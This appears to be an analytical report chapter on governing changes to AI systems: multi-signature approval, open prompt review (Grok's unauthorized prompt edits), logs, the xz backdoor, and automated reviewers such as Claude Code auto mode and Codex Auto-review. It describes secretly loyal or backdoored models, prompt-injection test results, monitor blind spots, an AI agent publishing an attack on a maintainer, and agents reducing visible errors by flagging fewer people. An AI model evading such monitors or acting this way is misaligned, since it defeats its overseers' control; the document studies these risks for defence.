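For 2-of-3, for example, the chance of abuse is the chance that exactly two approvers are corrupt plus the chance that all three are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 makes both abuse and paralysis less likely, because it adds spare approvers as well as raising the number who must agree. It also takes two more people's time for every decision. If the number of approvers stays fixed, requiring more signatures reduces the risk of abuse but increases the risk of paralysis. With five people, going from three required signatures to five makes abuse thousands of times less likely, but the group can then act only 59% of the time. Under 5-of-5,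 a single approver can also hold up a good change to extract a favour.

The approvers' independence matters more than any of these numbers. If there is a 2% chance that one person controls every approver, perhaps because a chief executive appointed them all and can dismiss them, the total risk of abuse is about 2.7% under 2-of-3, 2.1% under 3-of-5 and 2.0% under 5-of-5. Requiring more signatures hardly helps because it doesn't reduce that 2%. This is the best argument for spreading approval across a company, its board, a government and a legislature instead of adding more managers. The drawback is that bodies with different interests will disagree more often, including about harmless changes.

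Requiring more people to approve a risky step than a safe one can help ease the conflict. For example, three of five approvers might have to agree before a new model goes into use, while any one of them could order a rollback. If a rollback also needed three approvals, a faulty model would keep running until three people had agreed.

Inaction is not always safe, though. Davidson told Filan that a plotter might need only 10% of a country's military AI to be secretly loyal if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. If most autonomous weapons had to wait for a quorum, a plotter who controlled a few that could act without one could win while the rest waited. A quorum requirement for military force therefore has to cover nearly all of that force, or allow an emergency response that the plotter cannot block.

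### Two-person rules in nuclear weapons and biometrics

The US military applies a two-person rule to nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon or certain critical components, and each must know enough about the task to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step.

The knowledge requirement is harder to meet in AI. A missile technician can learn what a correct procedure looks like, but an engineer reading training code may not be able to tell what the resulting model will be loyal to. The nuclear rule also binds only the people who guard, maintain and launch the weapons, while the president can order their use alone. The same rule copied directly into an AI company would constrain the engineers but not the chief executive.

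European law has a two-person rule for one use of AI. Article 14(5) of the AI Act covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities can be exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, although a mistaken match can lead them to arrest someone. The rule guards mainly against mistakes, and it applies only to the system's results, so a company could retrain the system without asking either of the two people.

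### The Pentagon's three signatures

The closest existing model for multi-party approval of changes comes from weapons policy. Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Department of Defense's 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

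Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Each review follows a 3-of-3 rule, so any one official can stop the weapon. At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. At the second, they check that tests have confirmed this and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

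The directive also requires a weapon that has already passed to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Smaller changes need fresh testing, with automated tools where feasible, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Much depends on what counts as substantial. The military service that owns the weapon submits it for review, and a working group advises on whether a review is needed, but only when asked. A service in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe its change as small.

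The three-signature requirement has other exceptions, which weaken it. The directive exempts weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects, as long as an operator supervises them. In cases of urgent military need, any one of the officials involved in the reviews can also ask the deputy secretary of defence, who outranks the under secretaries, for a waiver. Two people can therefore bypass a rule that normally requires three.

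When the policy was revised in 2023, more than ten years after the first version, there was also little public evidence that the three officials had ever stopped anything. Breaking Defense's coverage of the revision quoted a statement suggesting that no programme had yet had to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or those that did had received waivers.

In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, although the decision about what to strike is moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They want the definition to include that software. Otherwise, an engineer could change how a whole fleet chooses its targets without triggering a review of any single drone.

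These terms may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a rapid revision, and asked what would protect soldiers and allies if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment (Gallego, 2026). The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), proposed that same month, would put requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law. A law would be harder to undo than the directive, which, as Forethought points out, the department could rescind at any time.

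### Two-party control at AI companies

AI companies have adopted two-party control mainly to prevent the theft of model weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND set out five levels of security that companies now use as a common scale. The first level should stop amateurs, the second professional hackers looking for easy targets, and the third criminal gangs and disgruntled insiders. The fourth should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and the fifth should stop those hackers' top-priority operations. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, uses these levels in its security recommendations for the company's most capable models.

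A high security level makes it harder for one employee to steal a model. It protects less against secret loyalties, because a chief executive who has a model retrained isn't stealing it and may already have every permission needed.

When Anthropic introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that access to model weights required authorisation by two people. The company had argued in 2023 that two-party control should cover every system used to develop, train and run advanced models. The security standard it adopted in 2025 was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, though the two-person requirement may still hinder them.

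Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and makes a recommendation about releasing it. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The leadership doesn't need the group's agreement, so it can release a model against the group's advice unless the board steps in.

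## The case for open review of changes, as in open-source software

When a company's own committee approves a change, outsiders usually see neither the change nor the objections to it. Open review would let anyone look for problems the approvers missed or chose to let through. Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to read and reuse, have worked this way for decades.

### How a change gets into an open project

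Most open-source projects keep their code in Git, a program that records every version, and host it on a site such as GitHub. A typical change goes through five steps:

1. A contributor edits a copy of the code and asks the project to accept the edit. GitHub calls this a pull request.
2. The site displays the difference from the old version, or "diff", with removed and added lines marked. In a program of a million lines, a reviewer may need to read only twenty.
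3. Anyone can comment on individual lines, and automated tests run.
4. A maintainer, one of the few people with authority over the project, accepts or refuses the edit.
5. Git stores the change with its author, date and explanation. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so rewriting an old entry alters every later hash and gives the tampering away.

Only the fourth step is an approval gate. The public can read and object, but a maintainer can ignore the objections.

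Open review suits a system prompt well, because the prompt is ordinary prose and a one-line change is easy to see. It also suits a model specification, though that may be long. Training code is readable too, but its effect depends on the data and the training run. A sceptic can often rebuild an ordinary program from its source and compare the result with the published copy, but hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training of a leading model, and most companies don't disclose enough for anyone to try. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that training data remains opaque, and that six developers, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored nothing on basic information about their models.

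Changes to a model's weights are hard for outsiders to review, even when a company publishes the weights. If a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights a little further, nearly all of them change, so the diff has billions of entries, such as 0.01372 becoming 0.01369. No entry corresponds to a topic or a rule, because the model's behaviour comes from all the numbers acting together. Some methods that need less computation put the new training into a small add-on file, but the numbers in that file are just as unreadable.

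Reviewers therefore ask both versions the same questions and compare the answers, which reveals a difference only if somebody thought to ask about it. Researchers can also compare the internal concepts the two versions use. This sometimes exposes an unexpected difference, but it is far from a line-by-line account of what changed.

### Grok's open prompt

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has been the longest public trial of open prompt review. xAI did not hide Grok's system prompt, and in February 2025 users of the social network X found a line in it telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the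 line after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said the system was working as it should.

That was partly right, because people outside xAI did catch a change that no colleague had reviewed. But they caught it only after it went live, and nothing at xAI had stopped one employee from making it alone.

By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but someone bypassed it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, that person added an instruction to the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about the name of a streaming service and a baseball player's salary. Neowin (2025) reported that xAI did not identify the person responsible.

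xAI's announcement also left unclear exactly what the person had written. The best-known version of the instruction came from Grok. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that Grok might have made it up, and noted that some people suspected the cause was a tool connected to Grok rather than the prompt.

xAI made three promises, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every alteration, add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. The prompts appeared within days.

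The first serious test came in July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison read the published prompts and guessed that two lines were to blame, including one that encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Two days later xAI blamed different wording, which told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* points out that this wording was missing from the published history, so the public record had led a careful reader to the wrong lines. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate publication.

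Within days, the same system worked as promised. xAI found that Grok 4, when asked what it thought, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions to match them. The company added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis, and Willison (2025) could link to the change on GitHub. Readers could also see that xAI later added three words to another new instruction.

The practice then lapsed. For the first two weeks of November 2025, xAI ran what it called a silent rollout, sending a growing share of users to early builds of Grok 4.1 before announcing the model. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the public prompt collection had last changed on 18 November 2025, although the company had updated three of its other projects in September. The collection had 66 open issues and 27 open pull requests, so people were still sending the feedback that xAI had asked for.

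Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI left its prompts unchanged for almost ten months or stopped publishing them. It is much more likely that xAI stopped publishing them, because it had revised them repeatedly within a week in July 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) nevertheless credited xAI with releasing its prompts regularly and dated the last update to December 2025.

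That same month xAI published the code of its coding tool, Grok Build. This release also followed a scandal. Users had discovered that running the tool in a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's servers. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reports that one user said it had taken passwords, documents and photos. xAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete the files. If the code had been public earlier, someone might have found the problem before the tool uploaded so many people's files, but only if they had read that part of the code.

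### What a published prompt leaves out

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, along with a log of changes. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited only Anthropic and xAI with publishing prompts, and the 2026 index named the same two out of nine developers. But Anthropic's log covers only the website and mobile apps, so it would not have shown the word limits that made Claude Code worse in April 2026. It also omits the tool descriptions, which tell Claude what each tool does and when to use it.

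Grok's published files are templates, with sections that the software includes or drops when a conversation begins. For example, one section appears only if search is on, and another only if memory is enabled. Readers can see every possible section but not the prompt that a particular user got. The model's input also includes search results, stored memories and earlier messages, which no published template contains.

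Other developers add text to prompts without documenting it. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 received the current date even when a programmer supplied a separate system prompt. Another user extracted what seemed to be the rest of the hidden text, which included a setting for answer length. OpenAI publishes the instructions for its coding agent, Codex, but not those for ChatGPT. Willison could therefore quote the Codex line against goblins in April 2026.

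Some behaviour can't be traced to any line in the system prompt. xAI said Grok searched for Musk's views because the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but was made by xAI, and so looked up what the company or Musk had said. Someone reviewing the prompt for bias toward Musk could have read every word and approved it.

### Public model specifications

Publishing prompts also gives a manipulator a reason to bias the model some other way. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that rewording a prompt suits an impulsive executive, while someone with a patient plan to sway public opinion could train the bias into the model. The group therefore wants companies to publish their model specifications too. It thinks the wording of a specification could matter enormously if AI becomes far more capable than people, for example if it tells the system to obey the chief executive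 even when that conflicts with the system's usual ethics.

A company could publish one specification and train its AI on another. The AI Futures Project relies on the threat of fraud charges for lying to investors to deter this, and it wants employees who report a secret specification to be protected and rewarded. This helps only if several people know about the secret specification, which may no longer be true once AI systems handle the training.

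OpenAI's Model Spec is the most developed public specification. The December 2025 version ran to about 28,000 words. OpenAI published the first version in May 2024 and has released at least six dated revisions since, most recently on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose an edit or comment on one, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send feedback, which OpenAI credits with many changes, but they have no part in the approval.

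A diff of the Model Spec also doesn't show exactly what changed in the model. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a new rule may appear before any model has learned it. Training can also teach a model something that contradicts the text, or lead it to give the right answers for reasons that fail in new situations. OpenAI has released test scenarios that outsiders can use to check whether its models follow at least some of the rules.

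Outsiders cannot check every promise that AI developers make. OpenAI promises in the Model Spec never to deliberately use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, but it keeps those messages private, so outsiders have to take its word.

A company's published text can fall far behind the one it uses in training. Anthropic's public constitution for Claude dated from May 2023 and listed 58 principles. In late 2025 a user extracted a much longer document from Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. The company published a new constitution in January 2026. Google and xAI had no detailed public specification when the Future of Life Institute reviewed them that summer, and Meta had only promised one.

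Even with both versions public, comparing them takes work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented the October revision as a reorganisation around five values. When text moves around, a simple diff marks old sentences as new. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had a comparison document made before reviewing the revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found many small edits but much the same philosophy, and complained that the new examples mostly illustrated easy cases. For Claude, Willison used Claude Code to turn Anthropic's page of prompts into a Git history with invented commit dates. In both cases, an outsider arranged a diff that an open-source site would have supplied automatically.

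### Logs that a device can check

The gap between Grok's published prompts and its real ones is an example of an old problem in software, where the program people run may not match the code reviewers read. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry standard meant to address this problem. At its higher levels, the service that builds a program signs a record of the source code it used, so a customer can reject a program built from any other code.

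Version 1.2 of the SLSA software security standard, released in November 2025, added levels for source code. At the highest level, the hosting platform must ensure that two trusted people, one of whom can be the author, agree to every change on a protected branch. If xAI's systems had accepted only prompts with a signed record of this approval, the person who skipped review in May 2025 would have needed an accomplice or a way to break the platform. The standard provides less assurance for model weights, because a signed record can show which code and data produced a model but not what the model learned.

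Apple goes further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes a log of the software versions the servers may run, and the phone checks it as follows:

1. Apple computes a hash of each software version and adds it to a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to alter old ones.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware measures the software that has loaded and signs the result together with the server's encryption key.
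3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measured version in the log.
4. If the version is there, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed the check can read it. If it isn't, the phone sends nothing.

The check takes little computation because the log is a tree of hashes. The software hashes neighbouring entries together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash at the top represents the whole log. To check that a version is in a log of n entries, the phone needs only about log₂ n hashes, or roughly 20 for a million entries. Altering or removing an old entry would change the top hash, which outside observers can compare over time.

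Apple also lets researchers examine the logged software. Phones check only that a version is in the log, so they will accept a harmful one that Apple has logged. But Apple cannot run a secret version, or give one targeted person different software, without leaving a public trace. If Grok's prompts had been part of such a log, the missing wording of July 2025 could not have reached users whose devices made this check.

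### Whether anyone is reading

Publication makes review possible, but somebody still has to do it. In the 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond summed up the hope behind open source as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. An alarming test of it involved xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include.

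One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained xz for years. From 2021, a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent useful patches. In 2022, other accounts, probably belonging to the same operation, complained that the project moved too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and mentioned long-term mental health problems. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that could have let the attacker take over many Linux servers.

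The attacker had hidden the harmful code inside compressed test files, which were public but which, like model weights, people could not understand by reading them. The script that activated the code was in the downloadable package but not in the public Git history, so a reviewer who read every diff would not have seen it.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in late March because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. The main stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted the release. Open code helped him trace the delay to its cause within days, which would have been much harder with a closed program. But no reviewer had caught the change when it was added, and the discovery depended on one person's curiosity about a small delay.

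Studies of ordinary defects have had mixed results. In 2009, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams examined a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw as files changed by fewer. The extra contributors may not have caused the flaws, since difficult and important files attract more people and more bugs. But the finding counts against a simple reading of Raymond's law.

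A project with thousands of contributors can also have very few people reviewing a given change. In 2014 Shane McIntosh and colleagues studied three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, and estimated that components where few changes were reviewed had up to two extra defects after release. Where changes were reviewed with little participation, the estimate was up to five. This study was observational too, but together the two studies suggest that what matters is how many people examine a change.

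AI has since made contributions much easier to write than to review. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool used in billions of devices, estimated in mid-2025 that about a fifth of the security reports the project received were AI-generated junk, and that only about 5% of that year's reports described a real vulnerability. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for such reports. That same month, tldraw, a drawing library, began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. In February, an AI agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer for the plotting library Matplotlib, after he declined its code. People had to write the complaints used in the operation against Collin, but an agent can now produce such complaints effortlessly.

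AI can also find real faults. In autumn 2025 Stenberg's team fixed dozens of bugs in curl after a researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent in a list he had compiled with AI tools and checked. Outside readers with AI could make review of a company's published prompts much more thorough, but the company would need staff to sort the good reports from the bad. The 27 unanswered pull requests for Grok's prompts give no sign that xAI had assigned anyone to do this.

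### What users can see of an update

Most people who depend on an AI system will never read its diffs. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines a problem that remains even with good records, in which an expert user gets a different answer to the same input after an update and cannot say why. People learn from experience when to trust a system, but after an update that experience may apply to a version that no longer exists. During xAI's silent rollout, someone who asked Grok the same question twice could have reached two different models without knowing it.

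Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish several reasons why users may not know about a change. The developer may not have recorded it, or may have buried the record in technical documents. The record may also be available but useless in practice, as when a doctor in an emergency has no time to read it. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system changes substantially, but a smaller retraining can stay within the limits already assessed and still change the answers for some patients.

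Telling users about every change would overload them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose that the developer track measures of performance and trustworthiness over time and notify each group of users when a change is large enough to affect their work. A hospital's technical staff might get more detail than its doctors. Like any list of "consequential" changes, this scheme can miss effects that nobody expected. A full public history is a useful backup because outsiders can search it after such effects appear.

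### Secrets and misuse

Companies have reasons to keep some changes private. Attackers can study a published safeguard for ways around it, and competitors can copy a training method that took years to develop. Publishing weights carries the greatest risk, because anyone can then train away the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. It also does little for reviewers, who cannot read a diff of the weights.

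The objection is weaker for system prompts, because a determined attacker can often get the text even when it is hidden. Users have repeatedly extracted hidden prompts, including the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode, which Willison obtained just by asking. Hiding a prompt still keeps it from ordinary users and journalists.

Specifications fall in between. The AI Futures Project concedes that a list of especially dangerous weapons techniques that a model must never mention would be dangerous to publish. The group would let a company redact that list if the company explained why and had independent experts confirm that the redaction hid nothing else. It cites a stricter precedent, in which nuclear scientists tested Anthropic's model without telling the company what they were looking for.

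The EU already has a form of restricted review. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI must describe how they intend a model to behave and include its system prompt in a report to the EU's AI Office. Google, which publishes neither, has signed, and so has xAI. Officials can therefore read material that is withheld from the public, but far fewer people will examine it, and they depend on the company to send the right text. A company could reduce this dependence by publishing a hash of the confidential text, as Apple does for its software, so that it could not replace the text later without being noticed.

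## The case for automated reviewers, with people for the riskiest changes

The unanswered pull requests for Grok's prompts suggest that reviewers are scarce, and rules that demand more approvals worsen the shortage. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that code review once kept pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Coding agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it. Supporters of automated review conclude that software should check every change and that people should study only the few that are irreversible, novel or far-reaching. A novel change may fail in a way that no existing test covers, and a far-reaching one may harm many users before anyone notices.

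A calculation with invented figures shows what this position depends on. Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes a week, 10 of them harmful, and has 50 hours to review them. If the team spreads its time evenly, each change gets three minutes, and reviewers might catch 20% of the harmful ones, or 2. If software instead picks out the 50 riskiest changes, each gets an hour, and reviewers might catch 80% of the harmful ones among them. When the software's selection contains a share s of all the harmful changes, people catch

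10 × s × 0.8 = 8s

This is more than 2 whenever s is above 25%. A random selection of 50 would contain only 5% of the harmful changes, so the software has to be much better than chance at judging risk, but it can be far from perfect. Any harmful changes it blocks by itself are a further gain.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), and they could also switch the checks off altogether. Auto mode gives the decision to a classifier, in this case a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. It works as follows:

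1. Actions that can't alter anything, such as searching files, go ahead at once. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect later.
2. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to the classifier. A fast first pass answers yes or no and leans toward blocking.
3. If the first pass flags an action, the classifier reasons about it step by step before deciding.
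4. The agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer way to do the task.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to the user. If the agent is running in a script with no user present, the program ends.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve a command, and left out the files and web pages because they might contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore lacks some context. For example, if an agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

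More than twenty default rules block actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or disabling logs. One rule stops the agent from changing its own permission settings. A user's request can authorise a risky action if it is specific enough, but "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches on a shared server. Some actions remain blocked even if the user asks for them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of sending secrets or private code to an outside service, which the user can do only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

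In tests on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the full classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The first pass alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. By using the full classifier, Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer false alarms. In most of the misses that its engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent.

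Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans in August 2026, after an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which people caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode's classifier did. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

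### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature. It takes most of its actions in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks it can reach. When Codex asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate reviewing agent decides whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to proceed in 4 of those 7 cases and asked the user in the other 3, so the user had 3 requests to answer instead of 720.

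On artificial test cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products against hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other material. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no reviewer, and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The test is therefore better evidence for Auto-review, although Anthropic presents it as a success for auto mode.

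### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Auto mode and Auto-review judge actions. The team that develops Claude Code uses the same approach for changes to the product, about 90% of which Claude writes. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Osmani and another colleague, describes the path of a typical change:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent that has not seen the earlier work reads the diff.
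2. Once the change becomes a pull request, automated tests run on several platforms, and a failure blocks it.
3. A group of agents looks for bugs, and others vote on whether each finding is real. Another review looks for security problems. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and requires approval from no person, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
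5. The tests run again on the latest version of the product with the change included.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version first. It then goes to users who have chosen early updates, and later to everyone else.
7. The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble, and can switch the change off or restore the old code.

According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), the changes that always need a person's approval include those to billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control the automated tests. An agent's approval never counts as a person's.

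The team wants most changes to need at most one person, who can be the author. It tracks both how much time people spend on review and how often changes fail, because saving review time helps little if engineers then spend that time on repairs. Wang reports that the share of changes the team had to reverse fell over the summer of 2026, even as the total number of changes grew.

A new automated reviewer needs a trial before a team relies on it. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, explains that new reviewers at first only post comments for people to approve, while the security team inserts malicious changes to test whether the reviewers find them. Later, people check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted toward risky code. Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third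 of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. Because the rest would still have got through, gradual release and rollback are essential to the design.

Anthropic has moved toward automatic approval in the products it sells as well. When it introduced its review tool in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, it promised that the tool "won't approve PRs" (pull requests) because that was a decision for people. In November 2026 it launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of reviewing agents. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents Claude Ship as an answer to growing queues of unreviewed code. One part of it, Claude Approvals, can approve a change wherever the customer's policy allows.

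### Changes approved in advance

Regulators similarly save attention by approving some kinds of changes in advance. A company describes the kind of change in a plan, along with a test and limits.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that continues to learn after it goes on sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. An unforeseen change counts as a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment, if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

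For credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III, however, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. A pre-approved change in Europe may therefore have been approved only by the provider, in its own plan.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a medical device. Congress wrote these "predetermined change control plans" into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI two years later. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, changes that follow the plan need no new application.

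Suppose a company sells software that marks chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them first. Its plan might contain the following, with invented figures:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retraining the model on X-rays of adults from more hospitals and scanners |
| Test | X-rays of 300 patients with a collapsed lung and 700 without, none of them used in training |
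| Limit | The new version must detect at least 94% of collapsed lungs and raise false alarms for no more than 10% of the other patients |
| Outside the plan | Reading children's X-rays, looking for pneumonia, working without a radiologist, or lowering the 94% limit |

If a new version fails, the company keeps the old one. The limits stay fixed from one version to the next. If the plan only required each version to be within one percentage point of the last, ten updates could lose a total of ten points without violating the plan.

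Even a fixed limit can let a bad version through by luck. To pass, a version must detect 282 of the 300 collapsed lungs. One that detects only 92% in the long run will still reach 282 about 12% of the time. If the company trains five such versions and tests each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.88⁵ ≈ 47%

A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts as well as the size of the error. FDA reviewers can ask for that once, before any retraining, whereas a reviewer who saw only the successful version might not know about the four failures.

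### An admission gate for a bank's agent

Akhtyamov, whose simulated bank-screening agents could change only their harness, designed them partly with Article 43(4) in mind. A bank could list the possible edits and the rule for admitting them in its technical documentation before it started using the system. The rule compares each proposed edit with the current version on past cases, and has two conditions:

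(b − c)/n − 1.96 × SE > 0

r/N ≤ 0.005

In the first condition, b is the number of errors that the edit corrects, c is the number of new errors of the same kind that it introduces, n is the number of cases where that kind of error is possible, and SE is the standard error, a measure of how much chance could affect the result. The improvement has to be larger than chance would easily explain. In the second condition, N is the number of cases that the current version gets right, and r is the number of those that the edited version would get wrong, which can be at most 0.5% of N.

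One rejected edit told the agent to stop flagging customers on the basis of formal designations, such as official listings. Among 4,561 harmless cases, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4, a net improvement of 6.2 percentage points that easily met the first condition. But it also turned 864 of 6,696 correct answers into wrong ones, and that rate of 12.9% was far above the limit.

A less careful check would have made this edit look better. In the simulation, bank staff reviewed every customer the agent flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw all the false alarms and few of the missed cases. An agent can reduce the errors staff see simply by flagging fewer people.

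The gate still depends on people to define a correct answer. When Akhtyamov changed the bank's rule but left the old answers attached to the past cases, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly the right edit. Once the answers matched the new rule, it could identify good edits again. But if people make a mistake when writing the new rule, the gate will admit edits that follow the mistake.

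The 0.5% limit could also block the correct edit. In the hardest setting, random errors in the simulation pushed that edit over the limit, and the agents failed to recover in half the runs. With the limit doubled to 1%, the agents recovered in all ten runs and no harmful edit got through.

The gate's record of admitting no harmful changes is weaker evidence than it seems. Akhtyamov checked the admitted edits on cases from the same period as those the gate had used, with answers from the same rule, so an edit that passed on one set would almost always pass on the other. The edits also came from a short list that included the right one, whereas a language model could write edits in free text, with side effects that nobody listed.

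### When author and reviewer share a blind spot

An automated reviewer is least useful if it makes the same mistakes as the author. paddo points out that Claude writes most of Claude Code and also does all the automated review. Five copies of one model can vote on a finding, but the vote will not help with a kind of bug that none of them recognises.

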